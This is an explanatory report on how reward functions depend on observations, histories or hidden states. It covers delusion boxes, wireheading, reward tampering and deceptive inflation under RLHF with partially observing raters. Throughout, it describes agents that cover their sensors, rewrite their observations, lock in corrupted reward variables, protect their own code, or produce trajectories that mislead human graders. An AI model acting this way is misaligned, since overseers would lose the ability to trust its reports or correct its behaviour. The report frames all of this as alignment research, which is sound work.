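# Reward functions over observations and actions, and the valuing of outcomes an agent cannot observe

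## What a reward function can depend on

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents which act, observe what follows and aim to collect as much reward as they can. A reward function is the rule that determines the reward, which is a number. In chess this rule is easy to write and apply because the whole board is in view. The task is harder for an office robot that should leave the furniture intact, because its camera points one way at a time and some of the furniture is behind doors. The robot's designer has to choose whether the reward function takes as its input the robot's own record of what it has done and seen, or the state of the office, including the parts the robot never looks at. The two choices lead to different behaviour, and only the second raises the question of how anyone can specify a value for outcomes that the agent cannot check.

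### The agent and its record

The usual formal picture has an agent and an environment that take turns. At each time step $t = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns an observation $o_t$. The robot in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) acts by moving the motors in its limbs and wheels and by sending data over a network, and it observes through cameras and other sensors. Its *history* at step $t$ is everything it has done and seen so far,

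$$h_t = a_0 o_0 a_1 o_1 \ldots a_{t-1} o_{t-1},$$

and its *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that assigns to each history an action, or a probability for each possible action. A cruder policy responds to the latest observation alone. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats that as the naive option for an agent with a partial view, since the longer record helps it to estimate what it cannot see at the moment.

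Rewards accumulate over time, and most of the theory gives later ones less weight. With a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a reward $R_t$ at step $t$ counts for $\gamma^t R_t$. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$ is its expected return, that is, the expected discounted total:

$$V_\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t\right].$$

A reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ after discounting, which is 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. This sum is a rough measure of how many steps ahead the agent looks.

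The agent does not usually know which environment it is in. Its *prior* $\zeta$ is a probability distribution over the candidates, and each observation shifts weight towards the candidates that gave it a high probability. *Bayesian regret* measures what the initial ignorance costs. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, compares the agent with a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start, and averages the shortfall over the prior:

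$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \zeta}\left[\max_{\pi'} V_\mu(\pi') - V_\mu(\pi)\right].$$

Suppose an agent has two levers, one that gives a reward of 1 at every pull and one that gives nothing, and its prior gives each lever an even chance of being the good one. The reward for a pull at step 0 arrives at step 1. An agent that tries one lever, and switches if nothing comes, loses a single reward of weight $\gamma$ half of the time, so its Bayesian regret is $\gamma/2$. An agent that knows which lever is good gets a total of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so a loss of less than one half is negligible in comparison. This is roughly what theorists mean when they say that an agent can *learn* its environment. Now suppose that pulling the wrong lever jams both for good. An irreversible event of this kind is called a *trap*, and here it raises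 the regret to half of the informed agent's total, which no policy can reduce.

### States behind the observations

So far, this report has described the environment only by how it turns actions into observations. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, also gives the environment a state. Actions change the state, and the agent receives only observations that depend on it. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* credits the idea to Åström in 1965 and to Kaelbling and colleagues in 1998. Kosoy's version has five parts: finite sets $S$ of states, $A$ of actions and $O$ of observations; a transition kernel $T$, which gives the probability $T(s', o \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ and produces observation $o$; and a reward function $R$ that assigns each state a number between 0 and 1. *Missingness-MDPs* (2026) uses a common variant in which the reward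 also depends on the action and a separate function of the state gives the observations. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next, so earlier events matter only through their effect on the current state.

In most work with these models, the agent receives its reward at every step even though it does not see the state. Kosoy drops this assumption without losing generality, because a designer can recover the usual case by including the reward in the observation.

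Suppose a cleaning robot works in a room with a vase in a closed cupboard. The vase is either whole or broken and the cupboard door is either open or shut, which gives four states. The vase starts whole. The robot can open the door, shut it or sweep the floor. Each sweep jolts the cupboard and has a one in ten chance of breaking the vase if it is still whole. The robot's camera shows a shut door, a whole vase or shards. The designer wants the vase to stay whole and considers three reward functions.

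| The reward depends on | Rule at each step | Vase whole | Broken, shards in view | Broken, seen earlier, door now shut | Broken, never seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the latest observation | 0 if the latest image shows shards, otherwise 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| the whole history | 0 if any image so far showed shards, otherwise 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| the hidden state | 1 if the vase is whole, 0 if it is broken | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

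The three rules give the same reward as long as the cupboard stays open, but they can differ once the door can shut. Under the first rule, a robot that sees shards can raise its reward from 0 to 1 by shutting the door. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes the same trick in an office robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. The second rule prevents this, since shards the robot has seen stay in the history, but it gives the robot a reason never to look. A robot that leaves the door shut receives 1 at every step, however often it jolts the cupboard. Sweeping beside a shut cupboard can reduce the robot's reward only under the third rule.

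The history is a richer input than this second rule suggests. In *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025), an agent earns a reward for sitting on a sofa only if it has visited the toilet first, so the reward depends on the agent's history, not just its current view of the sofa. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) defines reward in general as a function $r(h_t, a_t, o_t)$ of the history, the next action and the observation that follows it. The textbook convention, in which the environment provides the reward as a separate signal, is a special case, because the signal can be part of the observation.

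A designer can even base the reward on the history instead of the state. Let $n$ be the number of sweeps since the robot last had evidence that the vase was whole. The reward is $0.9^n$, the probability that the vase is still whole, or 0 once shards have appeared. For every policy, the expected total reward is the same as under the third rule, and the robot gains nothing by shutting the door or leaving it shut. After seven sweeps without evidence either way, the reward is about 0.48. Amodei and colleagues note that an equivalent function of actions and observations always exists, but that it often involves long-term dependencies that make it prohibitively hard to use.

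Another problem matters more for the theory than the computing time does. The figure 0.9 comes from the POMDP, so a reward function written this way includes a model of the cupboard, and errors in that model become errors in the values it assigns. If the true rate of breakage is one in five, for example, the formula gives too much reward for every unobserved sweep.

### Rewards that the agent does not perceive

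Kosoy's first example of a hidden outcome involves a person giving to charity. Alice lives in Dominica and gives money to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. If the gift works, a person lives who would otherwise have died, but Alice usually doesn't see this at the time, and may never see it. She still knows what she wants, even though it happens somewhere else.

A reward is *perceptible* if the agent can read it off or compute it from its history when the reward accrues. The score in a video game is perceptible, and so are the first two vase rewards. A reward is *imperceptible* if the history does not determine its value at that moment. An experiment may still give evidence of it. Alice could pay for a survey of the villages that received bed nets, and the robot can open the door. Such evidence may be late or incomplete. A whole vase today proves that the vase was whole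 on every earlier day, but shards do not show when it broke. Some imperceptible rewards are also *unobservable*, meaning that no possible experiment gives any evidence of them. Kosoy gives the contrasting example of an Alice who cares about a being whose existence and condition make no difference to anything in the world.

An outcome is perceptible or imperceptible to a particular agent. A nurse at the bedside watches the patient recover, so a reward for that recovery is perceptible to her but imperceptible to Alice. A state-based reward can be either. The third vase reward depends on the state of the world, and the robot can determine its value from its camera when the cupboard is open. Shutting the cupboard leaves that value unchanged, but the robot can no longer tell what it is.

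Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can always observe its rewards. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes this assumption, then studies environments in which the agent can observe some rewards only sometimes or never. There are practical reasons to drop the assumption. Kosoy points out that a designer may want an agent to estimate its reward by asking people, and that asking them at every step is impractical.

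### Why designers start from histories, and why they want more

Rewards over histories are popular, despite being easy to satisfy in the wrong way, mainly because an agent has a history in any kind of world. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) work on the theory of agents that can succeed across a vast array of environments. A designer of such an agent cannot assume the Markov property or fix a list of states in advance, but can assign a utility to each possible sequence of actions and observations. The discounted sum of rewards is one of many such utilities. Wyeth and Hutter want the wider class partly because an agent that maximises a reward from outside might seek power at the expense of the people who administer the reward.

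For states, a great deal depends on what the designer knows beforehand. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, distinguishes three situations. In chess the designer knows the environment completely and can write a utility function over its states from the outset. If she knows nothing about the environment, she cannot write one at all. The physical world falls in between: she knows that it contains people, buildings and pollutants, but she does not know how a learning agent's model will come to represent them. Hibbard's proposal is to equip the agent with descriptions of what matters, as text, images or tables of numbers, and to have it match these to structures in the model that it learns. The utility of a history is then an average over what the model may have been doing behind the observations:

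$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z),$$

where $q$ is the learned model and $z$ runs over the possible sequences of its internal states. The vase formula $0.9^n$ is a small instance, with a model that the designer supplied instead of one that the robot learned. The proposal has a price that Hibbard states openly. The descriptions amount to prior assumptions about the environment, and if they match nothing in the learned model, the agent fails or goes on searching.

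Hibbard accepts this drawback because he cares about things he cannot always observe, such as his dogs. They are out of sight as he writes, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, infers from the silence that they are resting, and judges them reasonably happy. Their happiness is one of his motives, and he evaluates it from his mental model of the house. A reward that depends only on the latest observation cannot account for the dogs while they are out of sight. Much of what people care about is like this, and a designer who wants a machine to serve such concerns needs a reward that depends on more than what its sensors currently detect. Hibbard bases the reward on a learned model. Kosoy instead replaces the model's states with *instrumental states*, which consist only of the probabilities of future observations under every possible course of action.

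### Reward as a standard and reward as a signal

This literature uses the word "reward" in two senses. In the first, a reward function defines which behaviour is best by ranking policies by their value $V_\mu(\pi)$, and the agent need not receive any reward signal. In the second, reward is a signal that an algorithm uses during training to adjust a system's parameters, which is why Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, objects to treating it as the system's goal. Kosoy, Hibbard, and Wyeth and Hutter mostly use the first sense. The difference matters for hidden outcomes. "The vase is whole" can serve as a standard while the cupboard is shut, but it cannot be used for training until someone unlocks the cupboard or a second camera shows the inside. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) allows for a designer who supplies the learning signal and may observe more than the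 agent does. Where the signal falls short of the standard, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) writes $r^*$ for the reward that represents the designer's preferences and $\hat{r}$ for the proxy that the agent optimises instead.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, compared a training signal based on observations with a standard based on outcomes. A simulated robot moves on a grid of 25 cells with four patches of dirt and a disposal bin. It can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The training signal is the number of cells that do not look dirty to a sensor, and the standard is the number of loads that reach the bin. Osei trained a small neural network for 500 episodes on the sensor's signal, with some extra guidance towards the dirt and the bin. The final policy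 covered two patches and delivered no dirt to the bin, scoring 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor and 0 on the standard.

The network's input included the rugs, so the agent had a full view of the dirt underneath, but the reward did not take that dirt into account. Better use of the agent's own record could therefore repair the fault. Osei subtracted a penalty for each time the robot covered dirt and for any dirt it still held at the end, and mixed demonstrations of honest cleaning into the training data. The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four loads. In this grid the gain on the sensor equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised events, so the penalty measures the sensor's error exactly. The evidence is slight, since it comes from one preprint with a single fixed layout, and its figures do not quite reconcile. Both robots finish at 23 on the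 sensor from what should be the same start, yet Osei reports a gain of 2 for the first and 3 for the second. The argument that the penalty measures the sensor's error still holds, because throwing a rug always hides the dirt. By contrast, a sweep beside the cupboard breaks the vase one time in ten, and the robot's record does not show whether the vase broke until the robot opens the door.

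## An agent that can rewrite its own observations

The robot beside the cupboard can overlook things, but whatever its camera shows is really there. A more capable machine might tape a photograph of a whole vase over the lens, or change the software that processes the images. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave four theoretical agents with different goals unlimited power to change their own observations, and concluded that three of them would naturally use it to deceive themselves.

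### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau call the device a *delusion box*. It sits between the world and the agent's sensors and applies a function $d$ to each observation, so when the world produces $o^e$, the agent receives $o = d(o^e)$. The agent writes $d$ itself, since each of its actions consists of a program for the box and an ordinary action that affects the world. At the start, the box passes observations through unchanged.

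Their agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment that fits its history and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. No real computer could run AIXI, but it reasons as well as any agent could, so what it does with the box is not due to poor reasoning. The four variants differ only in how they assign utility to a history and how they weight future steps.

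The first is an ordinary reward-seeker. Its reward is part of its observation, so it can program the box to replace the reward with 1, the maximum, and leave the rest of the observation alone. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let $r$, which is less than 1, be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it does not use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$, since the agent gets 1 if the box exists and cannot get less than 0 if it does not. Not using it is worth at most $rP + (1-P)$, a figure that generously assumes a perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

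$$P > rP + (1-P), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad P > \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

For $r = 0.8$ the threshold is $1/1.2$, or about 0.83. At $P = 0.9$ the box is worth at least 0.9 and honest work at most 0.82. If honest work yields only 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.67. These thresholds are upper limits. An agent that expects 0.8 from honest work whether or not there is a box will switch once $P$ passes 0.8, if not earlier. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for $P$ to be as high as the argument needs. The inequality therefore covers only what a reward-seeker does once it is fairly sure there is a box, not how likely it is to find one.

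The second agent seeks a goal that its designer has defined by a sequence of observations. It can reach the goal only once, and each step of delay halves the utility. Suppose reaching the goal without the box takes $\ell$ actions, and the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the definition has length $n$. The agent will use the box once $P > 2^{n-\ell}$, if not before. If tidying a room takes ten steps and three images of a tidy room would satisfy the definition, the threshold is $2^{-7}$, less than one per cent.

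The third agent gets utility from predicting its next observation correctly. Every wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight on candidate environments, so the agent makes roughly $\log_2(1/p)$ errors before it settles on a hypothesis with prior probability $p$. The hypothesis that some delusion box exists has a higher prior than any complete description of a particular world containing one. If the two priors were $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-100}$, the agent would make about ten errors before it believed in the box and about a hundred before it understood the world containing it. Once the agent believes in the box, it programs the box to produce a predictable sequence of observations and makes no more errors.

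Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker to a drug user who keeps the ability to reason and to perceive the world. The goal-seeker and the predictor are worse off because they have to replace their observations, which blinds them.

The fourth agent seeks knowledge. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the environments that fit its history, measured at a fixed distance in the future. It does best when its observations rule out as many environments as possible. The box does not help with this, because the agent wrote the program and every world with a working box would produce the same output. However long the agent watches that output, $\rho(h)$ cannot fall below the combined weight of those worlds. By observing the real world, the agent can rule out most of them as well. The box is useful to the other three agents because they want observations with a certain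 content, which they can manufacture, rather than new information.

Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeker may therefore be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. Designers who want something other than knowledge will find this solution hard to accept. A knowledge-seeker has no reason to keep a vase whole, and some reason to smash it if it cannot predict where the pieces will land. Hibbard makes the more general point that the knowledge-seeker's utility function is very specialised, and looks for a remedy that would work for many kinds of task.

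He also remarks that the arguments about the box look formal but are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau are open about this and mostly call them "statements" and "arguments". The argument about the reward-seeker is close to a proof, given its assumptions, because it needs little more than the inequality above. The argument about the knowledge-seeker is weaker. It covers an agent that already knows the true environment, and concludes only that this agent will not use the box *consistently*. Ring and Orseau expect an agent that still has to learn its environment to behave the same way, but they do not show this.

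The second half of Ring and Orseau's paper allows the environment to read and overwrite the agent's code. A reward-seeker with a box can then have a reward of 1 for as long as its code survives, so only the loss of its code can reduce its reward. They work through a simple case in which the only possible replacement is a program that sets the box to output 0 permanently. The optimal reward-seeker then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. Such an agent would have a reason to remove anything in the world that might threaten it, so it would not sit idle with its box.

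### A utility function in place of the reward signal

Researchers call this kind of short cut *wireheading*, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats neglected food to press a lever that stimulated the pleasure centre of their brains. Daniel Dewey discussed the problem in *Learning What to Value* (2011), in the same year as Ring and Orseau. As Hibbard recounts it, Dewey argues that reward-seekers will alter their environment to obtain reward whether or not they achieve what their designers wanted. Dewey's alternative, which he calls *observation-utility maximisation*, has no reward signal. The designer gives the agent a utility function $U$ over histories, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value of $U(h)$ according to its own predictions.

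For a designer who cannot write down $U$, Dewey has a second version. The agent starts with a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule for what counts as evidence about them, and it gives each history the score

$$\sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h).$$

A scenario from Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, shows what this repairs. A program that maintains a computer system notices that one variable in memory moves in step with its reward. It raises the variable far beyond the normal range, then encrypts the system so that nothing can lower the variable again. This makes sense for an agent that predicts the rewards it will receive and tries to make them large. An agent with a fixed function over histories predicts what it will do and see, and scores the result with its current function. A larger number in memory does not improve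 the score of any history, so the agent has no reason to change it.

Dewey's agent can still manipulate its observations. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a surveillance system meant to reduce crime, which short-circuits its cameras so that no crime appears. If $U$ penalizes only the crimes on film, blank footage gets a perfect score. Dewey's design removes the incentive to falsify the reward, but the delusion box falsifies observations, so it is as attractive as before to an agent whose utility is a function of observations.

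A history also contains actions, so a designer could let $U$ be 0 for every history in which the agent has touched the box. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, show that such a reward function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. The function gives reward only as long as the agent has followed that policy exactly. They concede that this is of little practical use, since anyone who can write down the policy can program it directly. The same construction works for every other deterministic policy, including one that switches on the box at the first step, so using a utility over histories does not in itself rule out any behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to any continuous utility function, which gives the designer even more functions to choose from. She still has to find one that detects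 forms of tampering she did not think of.

Another weakness of Dewey's second version is that the evidence about $U$ comes through the same sensors. Everitt and colleagues discuss a closely related type of agent, which learns the intended reward function from user-provided data. Such an agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn from experience how the data relate to that reward, and the designer has to specify the relation in advance. Designers often assume that the user acts more or less rationally in pursuit of the task, but Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption does not describe data the agent has corrupted.

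### Utility computed from inferred states

Hibbard proposes model-based utility as a solution to the delusion box. The agent first has a training period in which its only aim is to learn how the world works. From its history $h$ it selects the model $q$ with the highest value of $P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$, where the prior $\rho(q) = 2^{-|q|}$ favours short programs. It then matches the designer's description of what matters to variables inside $q$, and must do this again if it later replaces the model. From then on it judges histories by equation 4 of his paper, which averages the designer's utility over the possible sequences $z$ of hidden states, weighting each by its probability $P(z \mid h, q)$. Because these probabilities depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations, using the box to rewrite its observations does not by itself raise the agent's utility.

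One of his two examples can be worked by hand. The world contains a bit, 0 or 1, that keeps its value for four steps before a fair coin decides the next value. At each step the agent bets on what the bit will be at the following step. It normally sees the bit, but it can use a simple delusion box to show itself any value it likes. An agent that doesn't use the box is certain to win three bets in four and has an even chance on the fourth, so its average utility is $(3 \times 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875$. How much the agent gains by using the box depends on how the designer defines a correct bet.

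| A bet is correct if it matches | Watching the bit | Using the box all the time |
|---|---|---|
| the next observation | 0.875 | 1 |
| the next value of the hidden bit | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Under the first definition, the agent can bet on 0 every time and make the display show 0. Hibbard uses the second definition. The agent has learned in training that the display and the bit are separate, because whenever it switched the box on for a step or two and then off again, the old value came back. Its model therefore doesn't treat what the box displays as evidence about the bit. If it left the box on, after a few steps it could only guess the bit, and its expected utility would fall from 0.875 to 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

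In his other example, the reward depends on a variable that no sensor ever shows. This variable copies the value that a visible variable had one step earlier. The visible variable follows a regular pattern, with a 1% chance of deviating at each step. An agent that watches the visible variable can determine the hidden one exactly. If it misses a single observation, it has to rely on the pattern and has a 0.99 chance of being right. The longer it goes without observing, the closer this chance gets to one half. The agent keeps its sensors in order so that it can go on inferring the hidden variable.

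Hibbard's utility is still a function of actions and observations. The agent has access to the bit only through its history, and equation 4 assigns one number to each history, as Dewey's $U$ does. Because the history includes actions, two histories with identical observations can have different utilities. A display of four zeros is good evidence if the box was off and worthless if it was on, and the recorded actions show which. Hibbard points out that a utility computed from observations alone could not make this distinction, and that his result therefore does not contradict Ring and Orseau, whose reward-seekers and goal-seekers use such utilities.

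Hibbard argues that such agents will not delude themselves because, to maximise utility, they have to sharpen the probabilities in equation 4, and for that they must keep observing. This holds in both examples, where the agent gets utility by guessing correctly, but not for every utility function over hidden states. If the cleaning robot's reward is based on the hidden state, its expected utility is just the probability that the vase is whole. Putting a photograph over the lens does not change that probability, and an honest look does not change it on average, since the chance of good news exactly balances the chance of bad. An agent with such a utility function therefore generally gains nothing by deceiving itself, and it loses something only if the missing information would have helped it to act, for example by telling the robot when to order a new vase. Hibbard himself mentions one exception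 to his argument, a deterministic world, in which an agent with an accurate model can predict everything and no longer needs to observe.

Hibbard proves that an agent will not change its utility function to one that the box can satisfy, because it judges the change by the utility function it has now. The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. The result applies to any utility function, including those that favour the box from the start.

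Hibbard acknowledges that he has only the two examples, and no general proof, for his central claim that model-based agents avoid self-delusion. The method relies on the prior assumptions in the designer's descriptions, and it also needs the learned model to be right. The short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* answers this last objection by pointing out that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This reply is fair for gross errors, but a model can be good enough to get a robot around the office and still be wrong about how often a jolt breaks a vase.

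Everitt and Hutter offer a way to measure such errors. They convert the designer's utility over the true states of the world into a utility over histories by averaging it, given what the agent has done and seen. This has the same form as equation 4 but uses the true environment in place of the learned model. (Kosoy's theory also contains an averaging operator, which fails to preserve some features of the original reward.) They define *misalignment* as the expected absolute difference between this converted utility and the agent's own, after putting both on a common scale. For example, if the vase actually breaks in one sweep out of five, its chance of being whole after seven unobserved sweeps is 0.21, while the robot's model gives 0.48. The robot can therefore overvalue a shut cupboard by 0.27 at that step even if it never tampers with its sensors.

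### Tampering with the inputs of a reward function

Hibbard's examples don't establish which features of a design remove the incentive to cheat. Everitt and colleagues study this question with *causal influence diagrams*, graphs in which arrows run from causes to effects and separate symbols mark the agent's decisions and rewards. Influencing a quantity can be a means to more reward only if the quantity lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. (They call such a means an instrumental goal, which is unrelated to Kosoy's instrumental rewards.) Without such a path, the agent has no incentive to influence the quantity, however capable it is. A path shows only that an incentive is possible.

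They distinguish two ways to tamper with a reward. An agent can alter the reward function, for example by rewriting the program that computes its score, or it can alter the information that the function receives. The delusion box is an extreme case of the second. A more mundane case is a self-driving car that exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. In their diagram for such cases, the observation depends on both the state of the world and a variable that describes how the sensors represent that state. The agent's action can change this variable, which changes the observation and therefore the reward, so the agent can increase its reward by tampering.

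In one example, an agent on a small grid should push a diamond into a goal area. It sees four cells at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal. Each step onto one special cell adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, like a sticker on a camera lens, but trying to add a fifth fake removes them all. The grid has only one real diamond, so the agent gets the most reward by covering all four cells of its view with fakes and then going to look at the goal.

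An agent that navigates by camera has some reason to keep the lens clean. Everitt and colleagues note that this reason does not extend to a separate camera used only by the reward function. A designer might install that second camera as a safeguard, but the agent could cover it without blocking its own view.

Besides the impractical reward for a single policy, they analyse a design based on Hibbard's idea. A planning agent usually maintains a *belief state*, a summary of its history that it uses to predict what it will observe next. In this design the reward function takes the belief state as input instead of the raw observation. A sticker on the lens then brings no reward as long as the agent's beliefs account for the sticker. In the grid they should, because the fakes can come off again, and the agent must track where the real diamond is to predict what it will see afterwards.

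If the agent's predictive model changes, the numbers $(0.9, 0.1)$ might go from meaning "probably whole" to meaning "probably broken". A fixed reward function would then favour the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. An agent that foresees this may want to protect its current model, perhaps even from improvements. Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem with an agent that plans as if its current model would govern all its later choices. Their diagram for this agent has no path from its actions through its future models to its rewards, so the agent has no incentive to influence those models. The result assumes that the reward function stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

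Even so, the design produces the intended behaviour only under two further conditions. The reward function must interpret the belief state correctly, or the agent can look for beliefs that the function misinterprets. The observations must also reveal, at least sometimes, how the task is going, since a belief state holds no more information than the history it summarises. Everitt and colleagues do not test the design on a working system, and they name empirical tests as an important next step.

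The second of these conditions limits which outcomes such an agent can value. When a model is trained to predict observations, representing the position of a diamond that may come back into view helps it predict. If no future observation depends on an outcome, the model predicts just as well without representing it. The agent's beliefs may then contain nothing about that outcome, in which case a reward function computed from those beliefs can't reward it.

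## A grader who sees only part of what happened

In practice, a reward often comes from a person or program that rates a record of what the agent did. This grader can give the wrong rating even if the agent has no delusion box and cannot tamper with its sensors, because the record may leave out something that matters.

### An ideal judge of camera images

Turner (2019), in *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, imagines a reward function that takes the latest image from the agent's camera and returns the rating that a wise and moral person would give it after long reflection. Many states of the world produce the same image and must therefore get the same rating, so even such a person has no good rating for some images. If the image is black, the robot could be in a dark room where all is well, or it could have a covered lens and a fire next to it. An image of people dying could be real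 or a skilful fake.

A reward based only on observations cannot express how good the situation is. The designer can only choose it for its effect on the agent's behaviour, which depends on what the agent can do. Turner's example is a reward proportional to the number of blue pixels. If the agent can only turn its camera, it will look for blue objects, but if it can show itself a solid blue image, it will do that forever. The reward can also fail when nobody interferes with the camera. In an example from a summary posted under Turner's essay, a reward for seeing blue may work well for a robot that should gather the blue blocks in a room, until the robot gets a brush and some blue paint. Turner concluded that nobody can tell whether a reward function is good without knowing the environment.

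He also suggested that a whole class of reward functions may contain none whose optimal policy is good. He did not prove this, but the room with the vase shows how it can happen. Suppose the designer wants the cupboard to stay shut and the vase to stay whole. A careless robot sweeps at every step beside the shut door, while a careful one never sweeps and only pushes the door, which is already shut. Both robots' cameras show a shut door at every step, so any reward that depends only on the latest image gives them the same total. The same is true if the reward depends on the last four images, or the last hundred.

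Turner expected the argument to hold for rewards that grade the last $n$ observations, unless $n$ is enormous, but to lose force when observations are rich. He said it does not apply to methods that grade whole trajectories, such as learning from human preferences, or to an agent that sees the whole state, at least in a deterministic environment with finitely many states. In such an environment, some reward function on states has a desirable policy as its only optimum, though rewards on single states have limits of their own in other settings.

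### What survives of the argument

Turner no longer endorses the essay because it treats a reward function as a specification of the agent's goal, a view he rejects in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He now compares reward in training to a learning rate, because it determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces the computations that led to an action. On this view, an agent rewarded for blue pixels need not want them. If it gathered blocks throughout training and never picked up the brush, no reward reinforced painting. We can then infer little about what this agent will do from the fact that a higher-scoring policy exists.

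This is a good objection to the prediction that a trained agent will find the paint, but it does not affect the point about information. The two robots beside the cupboard receive identical rewards, so neither can learn from the rewards to be careful, whatever reward does to a neural network. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, several rival accounts of AI motivation share the principle that we should expect an AI to have motivations that produce behaviour that leads training to select those motivations. If careless sweeping scores as well as careful sweeping, training does not select against carelessness. The point also holds when reward is used only to rank policies, since a ranking based on images puts the two robots level.

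### A person reading a log file

Grading whole trajectories does not help if the grader sees only part of each one. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to fine-tune chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a simple form of RLHF, a person compares pairs of trajectories and picks the one she prefers. An algorithm fits a reward function to her choices and then trains the agent to maximise it. Lang and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state, so only the person has a partial view.

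Let $\vec{s}$ be the sequence of states that actually occurs and $G(\vec{s})$ its return by the person's own standards. She sees only a sequence of observations $\vec{o}$, from which she forms a belief $B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})$ about what happened. Her rating of $\vec{o}$ is the average return under that belief,

$$(\mathbf{B}G)(\vec{o}) = \sum_{\vec{s}} B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})\, G(\vec{s}),$$

and she prefers $\vec{o}$ to $\vec{o}\,'$ with probability

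$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[(\mathbf{B}G)(\vec{o}) - (\mathbf{B}G)(\vec{o}\,')]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The constant $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the option she rates higher. With $\beta = 1$ and a difference of 2 between the ratings, she picks it 88% of the time. Real people are less consistent than this, and Lang and colleagues call the assumption optimistic.

If she saw everything, enough comparisons would determine $G$ up to an added constant, because each probability reveals the difference between two returns. The constant has no effect on which policy is best. Standard RLHF assumes that she does see everything. If each state produces one definite observation, and $\vec{O}(\vec{s})$ is the record that $\vec{s}$ produces, the algorithm learns the function

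$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(\vec{s}) = (\mathbf{B}G)(\vec{O}(\vec{s})).$$

The agent then maximises $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$, the expected value of $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$, instead of the expected true return $J$, so it learns to produce trajectories that look good to the person.

She can err in two directions. Her *overestimation error* on a trajectory is $E^+ = \max(0, G_{\mathrm{obs}} - G)$, and her *underestimation error* is $E^- = \max(0, G - G_{\mathrm{obs}})$. A bar over either symbol denotes its average under a policy. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two kinds of failure, relative to a reference policy:

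- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher $\bar{E}^+$ and a higher $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ than the reference policy. It looks better, and it leads the person to overestimate more.
- A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower $\bar{E}^-$ and a lower $J$. It corrects the person's underestimates at the expense of the task, like a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how hard he worked and leaves no time to plan the next week.

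Theorem 4.5 of the paper concerns two policies. The policy $\pi^*$ is optimal for $J$ but not for $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$, and $\pi^*_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is optimal for $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ but not for $J$. If observations are deterministic, $\pi^*_{\mathrm{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to $\pi^*$. The reason is short. For every policy,

$$J_{\mathrm{obs}} = J + \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-.$$

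Since $\pi^*_{\mathrm{obs}}$ has the higher $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ and the lower $J$, it must also have a higher $\bar{E}^+$ or a lower $\bar{E}^-$. It is a case of deceptive inflation if $\bar{E}^+$ is higher, and of overjustification if $\bar{E}^-$ is lower. Neither definition requires the agent to intend to mislead anyone. Turner's later objection also applies here, because the theorem describes optimal policies and a trained network may not learn one.

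### Hiding an error message

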